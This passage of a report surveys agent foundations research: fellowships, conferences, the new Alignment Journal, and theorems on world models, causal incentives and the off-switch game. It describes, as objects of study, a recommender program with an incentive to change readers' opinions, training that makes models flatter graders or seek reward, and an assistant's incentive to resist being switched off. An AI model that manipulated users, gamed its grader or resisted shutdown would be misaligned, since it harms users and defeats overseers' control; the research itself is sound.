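In 2025 Dovetail was "especially looking for people based in the UK". In 2026 it required applicants to live in Britain and have the right to work there, according to *Research Fellowship (2026)*, a summary of the advertisement. ARIA's focus on Britain probably explains the change. Ku, who studied at Harvard, and Faustino, at the University of São Paulo, could not have joined from abroad under the 2026 rule.

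Dovetail also looked for fellows at universities. In April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised the fellowship to people with strong mathematical research ability, whether or not they had worked on AI safety. The deadline was 17 May, and fellows had to start by 1 June.

### What later members proved

At least seven fellows took part in the round that began in late 2025. One of them, Santiago Cifuentes, wrote *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which extends a theorem that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal how its environment works. Cifuentes removed the original theorem's assumptions that the agent never acts at random and can see everything relevant.

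A simple choice shows why acting at random does not hide what an agent knows. Suppose an agent must pursue one of two goals, and its chance of success is never more than 20 percent below the best possible. If one goal would succeed 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. If it picks the easier goal with probability *p*, then

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.72,

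so *p* is at least 0.775. If the chances are 60 and 40 percent, the same calculation allows *p* to be as low as 0.4, and the agent can favour the harder goal. Its choices are therefore uninformative when the odds are close, but they have to follow the odds when one goal is clearly easier. An observer can vary the goals and estimate the probabilities in the environment from the agent's choices, though less accurately than for an agent that never randomises.

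Cifuentes also showed that the agent can be less versatile than the original theorem required. The number of goals it must handle still grows exponentially with the length of the plans, but in the original theorem it grew far faster.

Cifuentes finished the paper about three months after joining, which seems to contradict Altair's estimate. But Dovetail's advertisement had listed a project on the same theorem, so Cifuentes could start from a published proof with clearly stated assumptions to remove. A newcomer can finish such a project much sooner than a project that begins with the search for a good definition.

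Faustino's first paper took much longer. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much someone learns about an environment from knowing the best way to act in it. They assumed the agent has one fixed reward to maximise, sees the exact state of its environment and always takes the same action in the same state. If there are *n* states and *m* possible actions in each, the best policy conveys exactly *n* log *m* bits about the environment.

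With three states and two actions, for example, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. Before we know anything about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be the best, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an equally likely environment that suits another. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out seven eighths of the possibilities, which is three bits of information. Fully describing the environment would take 12 separate probabilities, so the policy reveals only a small part of it.

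This work began with fellows who joined in 2024, and the paper appeared in 2026. The paper also gave Altair the kind of result he had lacked when he doubted his ability. Harwood and colleagues thanked Cifuentes and two other fellows, Guillermo Martin and Winter Cross, for comments on the draft. By then the group had enough people with related interests to check each other's work.

Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* returned to the problem from Altair's camp project. It considers an agent with a limited number of internal states in a world that keeps growing. A lookup table has a fixed number of entries and takes one default action in any situation it doesn't list. As the world grows, unlisted situations come to outnumber listed ones, and in the long run the table does no better than always taking the default action. An agent whose success grows faster than every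 single-action policy's must therefore be more than a lookup table. Cross proved that such an agent's internal states must contain at least two separate loops that lead to different actions, which let it recognise patterns shared by infinitely many situations.

The theorem links behaviour to structure, which is what the camp team had hoped to do two years earlier. But it falls far short of showing that successful agents must plan or have goals, since a device that only checks whether a string of digits ends in 0 or 1 also has two such loops. Cross kept working with Dovetail after the fellowship and wrote two more posts, one about when unlimited optimisation is catastrophic.

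The other fellows again worked on a wide range of subjects, including when a reward signal can represent a goal and which kinds of behaviour need only limited memory, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*. Margot Stakenborg argued that AI systems form similar concepts mainly because people train them on similar data, and that physics has no single correct set of concepts. Her argument challenges John Wentworth and David Lorell's research on natural latents.

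A small group can also lose a project without doing anything wrong. Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who now works at Resolution, planned to try for a prize Wentworth and Lorell had offered for a proof about natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof themselves just before Harwood and Gillen started.

### Kosoy asks for more experience

Kosoy wanted people with much more training for the 2026 PIBBSS Fellowship. Applicants had to have proved original theorems, as with the 2022 job at ALTER. Kosoy did not require formal qualifications, but expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science and strongly preferred people who had written an academic paper.

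The fellows choose from a list of projects and work alone or in groups. In a typical project, a fellow takes an idea from the learning-theoretic agenda that nobody has yet explained fully and writes a more rigorous account of it, perhaps proving some basic results. Kosoy has used projects of similar difficulty with MATS scholars. Exceptional fellows might receive a paid fellowship at CORAL afterwards if there is enough money.

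These projects resemble the explainers that Altair's fellows wrote, although Kosoy's fellows can already prove theorems. This suggests that a lack of mathematical skill is only part of the reason for the delay. Even an experienced mathematician has to learn which questions matter in an unfamiliar field and why earlier attempts at them failed.

Kosoy's list prevents the problem Altair had with four unrelated projects, because the mentor already understands every topic on it. It also makes the fellows' work more useful to Kosoy, who thinks the agenda has many tasks ready for others to take on. But the list makes fellows less likely to develop their own direction.

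### Refine tried to create new agendas

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company that also did alignment research, ran a three-month programme called Refine. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, thought that established researchers pass on their own way of seeing the problem to the people they train. Refine tried to avoid this by having one general mentor, Shimi, who would comment on any approach (Conjecture, *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, 2022). This would also save the time of the few experienced theorists, although Kosoy, Wentworth and three others agreed to assess some of the work at the end.

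LTFF paid for the first cohort, which ran from August to October with five participants. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people gain knowledge about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed them with Shimi and either developed them or wrote up why they had stopped.

Refine was meant to help each participant develop a radically different research agenda. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the programme zero out of five by that standard. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were fairly close to existing approaches. Another was still developing an idea, one had turned to helping the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment. Together they had written about 25 posts, and all five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

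Shimi blamed several parts of the design. The advertisements appeared mostly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were too similar. Most participants were strong candidates, but each needed to improve in at least one important respect, such as coming up with ideas or coping with the strain of independent work. Shimi also thought the programme should have begun with a quick survey of existing research and practice at finding flaws in it. Participants came to understand the alignment problem well, but only after much of the mentoring had taken place.

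The score came only a few weeks after the programme ended, and two participants have since become prominent in the field. Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal in 2023, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel now runs Iliad. Refine may have helped them, but two of the five already knew the field well, so nobody can say how much of their later work is due to the programme. When a reader asked whether similar programmes had published their success rates, Shimi knew of none that had.

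| Programme | Whom it wanted | Projects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, 2024 | People close to Altair's interests and level | Mostly the fellow's choice | 3 months, then 4 more |
| Dovetail, 2025 | People ready for graduate-level research | A proposal agreed with the leaders | 10 weeks, up to a year for some |
| Kosoy, 2026 | People who had proved original theorems | Chosen from Kosoy's list | About 3 months |
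| Refine, 2022 | Resourceful people with unusual ideas | The participant's own idea | 3 months |

### Why these groups stay small

Shimi did not plan another cohort, partly because MATS and PIBBSS were growing and partly because he thought his own research was more neglected than training. Altair had leaned towards leading instead of doing research. Each had found it hard to do both well.

In 2024 Altair planned to meet each fellow two to five times a week. If each meeting took an hour and involved one fellow, four fellows would take up 8 to 20 hours of his week, not counting time spent reading drafts and following up references. A shared project would need fewer meetings, because he could explain things to everyone at once. Adding Harwood as a leader helped, but the next round had at least seven fellows, so each leader still had three or four to supervise.

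Short grants make it harder to recoup the time spent on training. If a newcomer needs six full-time weeks of training, a ten-week fellow spends 60 percent of the fellowship learning, while someone who stays for a year spends about 12 percent of that year. At Dovetail's 2025 salary, including pay during training, each week of research costs about £1,730 for the ten-week fellow and about £780 for the one who stays. If training takes three months, the ten-week fellow does no research. Dovetail treats the ten weeks partly as a trial, so they can still be worthwhile if the leaders keep the most promising people.

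Altair said in 2025 that he wanted enough money to hire people full-time for at least a year. He paid one future fellow with his own money before the LTFF grant arrived, and later opened a Patreon page for small donations. ARIA's grant let Dovetail keep some fellows for a year, but it too was temporary. Harwood joined the camp project in January 2024 and was leading fellows by September 2025, so a newcomer became a second mentor in about 20 months.

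## Where do the researchers meet and publish?

Theorists meet mainly at two recurring conferences, ILIAD in Berkeley and a smaller one on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They publish mostly on two forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a post can get informed comments within hours but counts for little in a university career. Iliad, the nonprofit that now runs both conferences, is helping to set up a peer-reviewed journal, which began inviting papers in 2026.

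### The meetings since 2023

The table lists the main meetings. Planned sizes come from the organisers' announcements, and actual attendance may have differed.

| Meeting | Date | Place | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory summit | June–July 2023 | Berkeley and online | about 40 in person, 140 online |
| Developmental interpretability conference | November 2023 | Oxford | full |
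| ILIAD | August–September 2024 | Berkeley | about 120 |
| Agent Foundations | March 2025 | Pittsburgh | 30 to 40 planned |
| ILIAD (Odyssey) | August 2025 | Berkeley | more than 100 |
| Agent Foundations | March 2026 | Pittsburgh | about 35 planned |
| ILIAD (Aeneid) | August 2026 | Berkeley | 150 to 200 planned |

The 2023 summit has the clearest results. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, invited anyone to register for free. The first week was for tutorials, which the Topos Institute streamed online, and the second was for research talks. Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden ran it. In a funding proposal on Manifund, they wrote that the summit had led to a new research agenda called developmental interpretability, the study of how networks develop as they train. The summit developed an idea Murfet had already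 sketched. The proposal helped them raise $142,000, and they launched Timaeus that October, about four months after the summit.

At least one paper is also linked to the summit. A lecture there presented early results on a toy network that has to store more features than it has room for. In a later report to donors on Manifund, the team said this work became a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues on the sudden changes such a network goes through as it learns. The summit gave the work an early audience, though the team might well have finished it anyway.

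Timaeus's founders organised three more events that autumn: a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne, and a week-long conference at Wytham Abbey in Oxford. The Oxford conference filled up, according to *Apply now for the DevInterp 2023 Fall Summit*.

### How ILIAD works

ILIAD is an "unconference", where participants propose and lead many of the sessions and choose which ones to attend. The organisers thought this was the best way to use participants' creativity. It also suits a field with few qualified judges, because no committee has to decide in advance which half-finished ideas deserve a talk. The organisers also scheduled workshops, because they accepted that some people find so much freedom frightening.

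The 2024 conference had five workshop tracks. Paul Riechers of Simplex led computational mechanics, and Hoogland led singular learning theory. Daniel Herrmann led agent foundations, and Tom Everitt led causal incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an agent has reason to influence. In the fifth track, John Wentworth asked how all this work fits together. Participants could follow as many tracks as they liked, or none.

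Researchers in these subjects study different questions about the same systems. If a neural network has learned to play a game, singular learning theory might show when in training its strategy formed, and computational mechanics might show what it has to remember about the game. A causal diagram could show whether it gains by tampering with its own score. Someone from the narrow field might ask whether it would let people switch it off. These researchers come from statistics, physics, computer science and philosophy, and would rarely meet at an ordinary academic conference.

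Entry to ILIAD is free, and the organisers help some of those who need it with travel and accommodation, probably because many theorists have no employer to pay their conference fees. Attendees must apply, however, and in 2024 one organiser told a disappointed applicant that there were many more applications than places.

The conference therefore relies on donors. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $326,630 for ILIAD's 2025 conference, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The money went to Epistea, a nonprofit based in Prague. With just over 100 attendees, that is about $3,000 per person, and the total would have paid one theorist at CORAL's rate for about 20 months. The grants came from the budget for building fields that deal with global catastrophes, so ILIAD did not have to compete directly with research proposals.

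### The meetings at Carnegie Mellon

The Carnegie Mellon conference is much closer to agent foundations in the narrow sense. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* lists possible topics including embedded agency, logical induction, several rival decision theories, infra-Bayesianism and how an agent should cope when its basic concepts turn out to be wrong. Iliad ran the 2026 meeting and called it the third in the series. Someone who planned to attend in 2025 remembered a 2023 conference, which was probably the first.

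A meeting of 35 people has more than twice as many people as the narrow field has full-time equivalents, so it has to draw on students and academics who mainly do other work. In 2025 the meeting was free and included lunch and dinner, but the organizers could not pay for travel or accommodation. This is a larger obstacle for an independent researcher in Europe than for a professor with a travel budget.

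The organisers of the Pittsburgh meeting invited papers in 2025 and let authors publish them elsewhere too, which makes it harder to link any particular paper to the meeting. No paper is as clearly linked to it as Chen and colleagues' paper is to the 2023 summit.

### What the forums offer

The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to *AI Alignment Forum* on the EA Forum. When the new site launched in October 2018, its founders wrote that they thought an online forum would now be a better way to coordinate researchers who worked in many organisations and had very different approaches. Two decades earlier, they wrote, they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal.

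Researchers can publish quickly on a forum, and the people who comment are those who find the work most interesting. When Timaeus was announced in 2023, its research relied on "phase transitions", or sudden changes during training. A reader asked whether anyone had shown that these occur in networks larger than toy examples, and pointed out that a sudden fall in a network's error does not by itself meet the physicists' definition.

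The reply distinguished two meanings of the term. In the first, training stays near one solution for a while and then moves to another. In the second, the most probable solution changes abruptly once the network has seen enough data. Timaeus's side conceded that nobody had yet established the second kind in realistic networks, though they were fairly confident it existed. A journal reviewer could have raised the same objection, but probably months later and where other readers couldn't see it.

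The new Alignment Journal's plans describe feedback on forums as very uneven, with deep expert review only for the most popular work. A long proof is especially likely to go unchecked, because checking one can take days and brings the reader no professional credit. Universities also regard forum discussion as informal, so a theorist who publishes only on forums has little to show a hiring committee.

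Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, report that some academics find alignment research sloppy and think it often reinvents known results, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, obsessed with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of these complaints.

Mainstream conferences have started to include related work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran an alignment track at its 2026 conference. AAAI's timetable allowed just over three months from full papers to final decisions. *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory (FAST)*, by Miehling, Reinecke and colleagues, invites work on how groups of AI agents behave, which is close to agent foundations in the broad sense. But the journal's founders think machine learning conferences generally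 favour short-term performance gains over understanding, and rush their reviewers.

### The ILIAD proceedings

Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel first tried to combine the two systems in a volume of papers from the 2024 conference. They published nine workshop papers in April 2025, about eight months after the meeting. They said this was far too slow, and it was more than twice as long as the AAAI timetable. Each author had to review two other submissions, assigned at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The editors also found it hard to keep a consistent standard. They had worried about getting too few submissions, but they received enough good papers.

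The editors changed the review process for the 2025 conference. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one, whether or not they liked the paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary with the paper's strengths and weaknesses. This came to about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The editors had expected authors to dispute the reviewer abstracts, but very few did.

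Abram Demski's paper for these proceedings shows what a reviewer abstract adds. Demski studied when an agent that uses updateless decision theory would keep it rather than rewrite itself to use another theory. Such an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation.

To answer this, Demski first had to define a fair test. If a rich eccentric fined everyone who used updateless decision theory, whatever they decided, its users would do better to abandon it, but the fine wouldn't show that the theory leads to bad decisions. Demski set out conditions that rule out such cases and proved two main results. Roughly, in certain fair problems an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, and under further conditions that trust is justified.

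Herrmann, who had led the agent foundations track in 2024, wrote the reviewer abstract. He thought the definition of fairness might be the more important contribution, because most ways of comparing decision theories assume an answer to the question in dispute. He also warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, that readers looking for surprising mathematics may be disappointed, and that the framework is a poor fit for more usual decision theories. A funder who could not follow the proofs would learn much more from this abstract than from the paper's acceptance.

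The same proceedings include the paper on wide neural networks and the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture. An anonymous reviewer called the paper's main result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of earlier work.

### The Alignment Journal

The new journal will use many of the same methods. Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are its managing editors, but eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Vanessa Kosoy, Murfet, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, Vincent Conitzer, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Tsimerman. Irving has left AISI for Resolution, and Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, works on AI safety at OpenAI.

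These names should help the journal's standing with universities, but they also show how small the field is. Any expert reviewer of a paper on infra-Bayesianism will probably know Kosoy. The journal therefore plans to have an adviser hear complaints against editors and to recruit reviewers from related fields.

Alignment Journal lists decision theory and agent foundations among the topics it particularly welcomes. Its main test is whether a paper's claim would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong" can qualify, as can failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain the failure. This partly addresses Nate Soares's 2018 complaint that AI venues had no place for papers that mainly clear up confusion.

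It is less clear whether the journal will accept more speculative philosophy. One reader told the editors that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and wanted the journal to include work that does not yet have firm concepts or data. The editors called this a big question and asked for examples of papers they should accept. This matters for agent foundations because informal argument in the field often comes well before any theorem.

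Reviewers will probably earn $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one proposed scheme, a review pays $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review is excellent. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review that arrived a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one that arrived two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The editors expect to spend about $3,000 on reviews for each paper. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the reviews would add 1.5 to 6 percent to that cost.

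Paying reviewers could lead editors to favour friends, or to prefer short papers because they cost less to review. Many government employees, including staff at AISI, and some foreign students cannot accept the money. They could ask the journal to donate it to charity instead, but the editors admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

The journal will announce papers while they are under review, so that any researcher can volunteer to review them. Others can therefore infer when a paper has been rejected. Authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference, which the ILIAD proceedings allowed. The journal accepts an expanded version of a conference paper if it contains substantial new results, but adding proofs omitted from the conference version is not enough. Young theorists may hesitate to submit their best results to a journal that has no reputation yet.

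Principles of Intelligence is the journal's fiscal sponsor, and Iliad provides much of the practical help. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, with additional money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Publishing and reading will both be free. *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) gives an eventual target of about a month from submission to publication, and April 2026 as the earliest expected date for the first submissions. In the second half of 2026, the journal was still accepting submissions only by invitation, and it planned to open them to everyone in October. It intends to publish each paper as soon as it is ready, rather than in issues.

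## What theory of agency is done in AI companies and universities?

Google DeepMind employs several researchers who study agency mathematically. In 2020 one of them, Tom Everitt, co-founded a group that works out what an AI agent has an incentive to know or control. In 2025 Everitt, Jonathan Richens and two colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its world. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed to related theory. University theorists are freer to choose their questions, but many are students or rely on the same donors as independent researchers.

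### Diagrams of incentives

Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group with Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto joined them. The group draws a situation as a diagram in which each point is a decision, a goal or another variable, and each arrow shows one affecting another. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains that such a diagram can show what an agent wants to know and control, even if nobody fully understands how the agent works inside.

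Suppose a program chooses news articles for a reader and its makers reward it for clicks. The articles affect the reader's opinions, and the opinions affect what the reader clicks on. This causal path from the program's choices to its reward can give it an incentive to change the reader's opinions. The makers could remove the path, and with it the incentive, by instead rewarding the clicks they would predict from the reader's original opinions, although the program might still change the reader's mind by accident.

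*Agent Incentives*, a 2021 conference paper by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, proves which patterns of arrows in a causal diagram make several kinds of incentive possible. Four of its five authors worked at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company.

The quality of a diagram like this depends on how well the person drawing it decides which parts of the situation are agents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a test for this in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rat learns to avoid a lever that starts to give shocks instead of food, whereas a rock rolls downhill whatever lies at the bottom. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames address a similar question, where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Ramana Kumar had also co-written the MIRI paper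 that most impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016.

Few members of the Causal Incentives Working Group worked for a company. Richens and Everitt (2024) listed 13 members in the slides for their talk on *Robust agents learn causal world models*: two at Google DeepMind, four at Oxford, two at Imperial College London and five at other universities. The group describes itself as a collection of researchers and invites anyone with related interests to get in touch, so it is a collaboration between people with other jobs or studies rather than an employer.

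Some of those university places were temporary. Carey was a research fellow while studying for a doctorate in statistics, according to a profile at LCFI, a research centre in Cambridge. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Everitt was still at Google DeepMind and still leading the group in November 2025, five years after it began.

### Must a capable agent have a model of its world?

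Four researchers at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) that a certain class of capable agents must have an internal picture of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such picture, because an agent can simply react to the world itself.

Richens and colleagues assume a simple world with a fixed number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions to choose from, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. They define a "world model" as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

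The agent must also be competent at many goals. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2, it must be at least 80 percent of the best possible chance.

An observer who can set the agent's goals and watch its choices can then estimate every probability in the world. If the true probability is *P* and the estimate is *Q*, the error satisfies

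|*Q* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, competence at goals of 101 steps guarantees an error of at most about 0.07. For goals of 1,001 steps, the bound is about 0.02.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent carefully chosen bets. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. The observer, who doesn't know this figure, asks the robot to press either a red or a green button and then push the door ten times. If the robot pressed red, it succeeds when the door opens at most *r* times, and if it pressed green, it succeeds when the door opens more than *r* times.

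The robot cannot influence the door, so its best choice is to bet on the more likely outcome. When *r* is 2, the door has a 62 percent chance of opening more than twice, so an ideal robot presses green. When *r* is 3, the door has a 65 percent chance of opening at most three times, so the robot presses red. The observer can work out from the change from green to red that the door opens on between 26 and 36 percent of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 29.6 and 30.6 percent.

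A less capable robot's choices reveal less. If it may fall 20 percent short of the best possible performance, it can choose the less likely outcome when the odds are close. The same switch after ten pushes would then show only that the door opens between 24 and 38 percent of the time. The observer can repeat this for every action in every state to build up the whole model.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action. A robot that has one chance to open the door needs to know whether pushing works better than pulling, but not how often either works.

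### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that someone could work out a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. A large enough lookup table would satisfy the theorem just as well as a program that plans, so Alex Altair's agent structure problem remains open. The theorem also doesn't show which goals an agent would pursue if nobody gave it any, a question that matters more for safety.

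The word "model" can also mislead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, from video generators to simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues define the term precisely, but a reader who imagines a map inside the agent's head will think the result is stronger than it is.

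Rare events are another gap. If an event happens one time in 100, goals of 101 steps and a 20 percent shortfall allow an error of up to 0.016. That is larger than the event's probability of 0.01, so the agent may know nothing about the event.

A sceptic could also object that the theorem assumes much of what it proves, because an agent that always bets well on a door must know the odds. The objection has some force, but Richens and colleagues need competence only at a small set of goals, and Cifuentes, whose extension of the theorem came out of Dovetail's fellowship, found simpler goals that also work. One is to choose between betting that the door will open on a single try and betting that it will stay shut several times in a row. If the door opens 30 percent of the time, an ideal robot prefers to bet on three failures in a row (34 percent) over one opening, but prefers one opening over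 four failures (24 percent). Those two choices alone show that the door's true rate is between 28 and 32 percent.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke their theorem's assumptions, training them in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The observer's method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average, and the error shrank with longer goals at about the rate the theory predicts. This is encouraging, but the world was tiny, and asking a separate series of questions about every possible event would be hopeless in a city or on the internet.

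In Cifuentes's extension to worlds that the agent cannot fully see, an agent to which every state looks the same can still do as well as possible at the goals in the proof. It can make one sensible bet and then act at random, because nothing penalises delay. It may reach a goal without noticing. The result holds because the goals refer to what happens rather than what the agent sees. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only its own observations need not know the underlying world, and that penalising delay might make the theorem false. Real AI systems usually face both hidden facts and deadlines.

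Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem showed that an agent able to adapt to large enough changes in its environment must know what causes what. For example, if two lamps always come on together, an agent can predict both without knowing which one switches on the other, but it needs to know once someone starts disconnecting lamps. Everitt (2025) concluded that handling new goals takes less causal knowledge than handling new environments, and described this as a hierarchy of agents' abilities.

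The 2025 theorem could help with plans such as ARIA's, because engineers might extract the world model from a capable agent instead of writing it themselves. They would still need a much faster way to extract it, and the model would be least accurate on rare events.

Company and independent theorists read each other's work. Richens and colleagues cite a 2021 discussion by John Wentworth to explain why Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators proves less than people often suppose. Cifuentes extended Richens and colleagues' own theorem within eight months of its appearance.

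### OpenAI, Anthropic and other parts of Google

Marcus Hutter, who invented the AIXI model, has worked at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 he and another team at Google published a theory of agents that predict their own actions as part of their environment. The theory is about embedded agency, one of MIRI's central subjects, so at least some agent foundations research in the narrow sense is done at a large company.

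Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) gives a mathematical account of how reinforcement learning (RL) shapes an AI system's behaviour. In RL, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Teun van der Weij led the seven authors, of whom four work at Apollo, a safety research organisation, and one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework measures the pressures that make a trait, such as flattering the grader, more or less common, and they tested it on real models.

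A crude example shows this kind of pressure. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers flatter the grader, and these score 0.8 on average while the rest score 0.5. If training repeated each kind of answer in proportion to its score, about 15 percent of the next round's answers would be flattering. Actual training is more complicated, and the framework is meant to separate the different reasons for such a change.

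One prediction is that more varied training, with the same computing budget, favours strategies that work on every kind of task. If 1,000 rounds of training cover 20 kinds of task equally, a skill that helps with one kind gets only 50 rounds of practice, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model that led to a similar prediction. One commenter on it pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward, so usefulness across tasks does not by itself identify a dangerous trait.

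This work counts as agent foundations in the broad sense because it concerns how a system comes to have goals. According to the paper, the wider research agenda belongs to the Apollo researchers and does not necessarily reflect the views of the other authors or their employers. Company staff can therefore help with the mathematics without committing the company to its implications.

One co-author from each company is not evidence of a permanent team. Jacob Tsimerman's job at OpenAI is not evidence of one either, since AI safety is a much wider subject than agency. AI companies seldom publish which research questions their staff work on, so it is hard to tell how many other people there do similar work.

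### University groups and their funders

Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon is probably the university group closest to MIRI's work on decision theory. The lab, which the Cooperative AI Foundation helps fund, studies problems that AI agents face more often than people do. For example, two programs may be able to read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate, and many copies of one program may have to make the same decision.

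At Berkeley, Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Open Philanthropy committed about $5.6 million to it over five years, more than ten times its grant to MIRI that year. Russell and three other Berkeley researchers soon produced a well-known result about the shutdown problem, called the off-switch game. If an assistant thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, going ahead is worth 2 points on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant instead proposes the plan and lets the user switch it off, the user stops it only if it is bad, and the average rises to 6.

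The assistant therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the assistant becomes certain of what the user wants, and weakens if the user often makes mistakes. Unlike Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which has a fixed goal, the Berkeley assistant is unsure of its goal and treats the user's decision as evidence about it. This makes the problem easier but does not solve it, since designers would have to make sure the uncertainty lasts.

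University researchers have continued this work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* cites a 2026 paper that extends the off-switch game to several agents, and another on when a group counts as a single agent. Lewis Hammond, who was at Oxford when he belonged to Everitt's group, co-wrote both. The foundation wants formal definitions of collective agency that people can apply to realistic systems. It thinks some existing definitions, including the one Hammond co-wrote, need too many observations and experiments or rely on descriptions that are hard to apply.

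At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute employed Carey, and ARIA paid for several projects. ARIA also paid for Fernando Rosas's work at Sussex. At Melbourne, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Edmund Lau helped write the 2023 paper, first presented at the singular learning theory summit, on sudden changes in a toy network. The university employed Murfet and Wei, so donors to the related group Timaeus did not have to fund all of the theory's development.

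### How do the two kinds of employer compare?

Both companies and universities let theorists publish. *General agents contain world models* appeared at a leading machine learning conference, as did Richens and Everitt's 2024 paper, which received an honourable mention for an outstanding paper award. Google DeepMind's staff also write for the online forums. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues aim to explain their programme to researchers from many backgrounds with as little jargon as possible.

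Doctoral students need papers to finish their degrees and find their next jobs, which encourages projects that produce a theorem within a year or two. Theorists at companies already have jobs, but they may have to persuade managers that their work matters to the company. Companies publish little about how they promote theorists, so it is hard to know whether a proof helps someone get promoted as much as a product improvement does.

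AI companies pay more than universities. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, compares salaries at the richest AI companies to those of professional athletes, and reports that shares could make some early employees billionaires. These offers go to a small elite, and there is no reason to think most theorists of agency receive them. Still, a mathematician who can also train large models gives up a lot of money by staying at a university.

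Access to a company's models matters less for theory than for most safety research. Proving the 2025 theorem required only pen and paper, and the accompanying experiment used a world small enough for an ordinary computer. The method also needs only the agent's choices, not its internal workings, so outsiders could in principle apply it to a system whose owner keeps the details secret. By contrast, researchers can properly test Van der Weij and colleagues' framework only by training models and measuring how they change, which costs far more and is easier with a company's help.

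Companies probably put more pressure on theorists to produce something useful than universities do, but funders of university research can too. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, is especially interested in theory that researchers also test in realistic settings. Its joint funding call with Google DeepMind lets that company influence what researchers outside it study.

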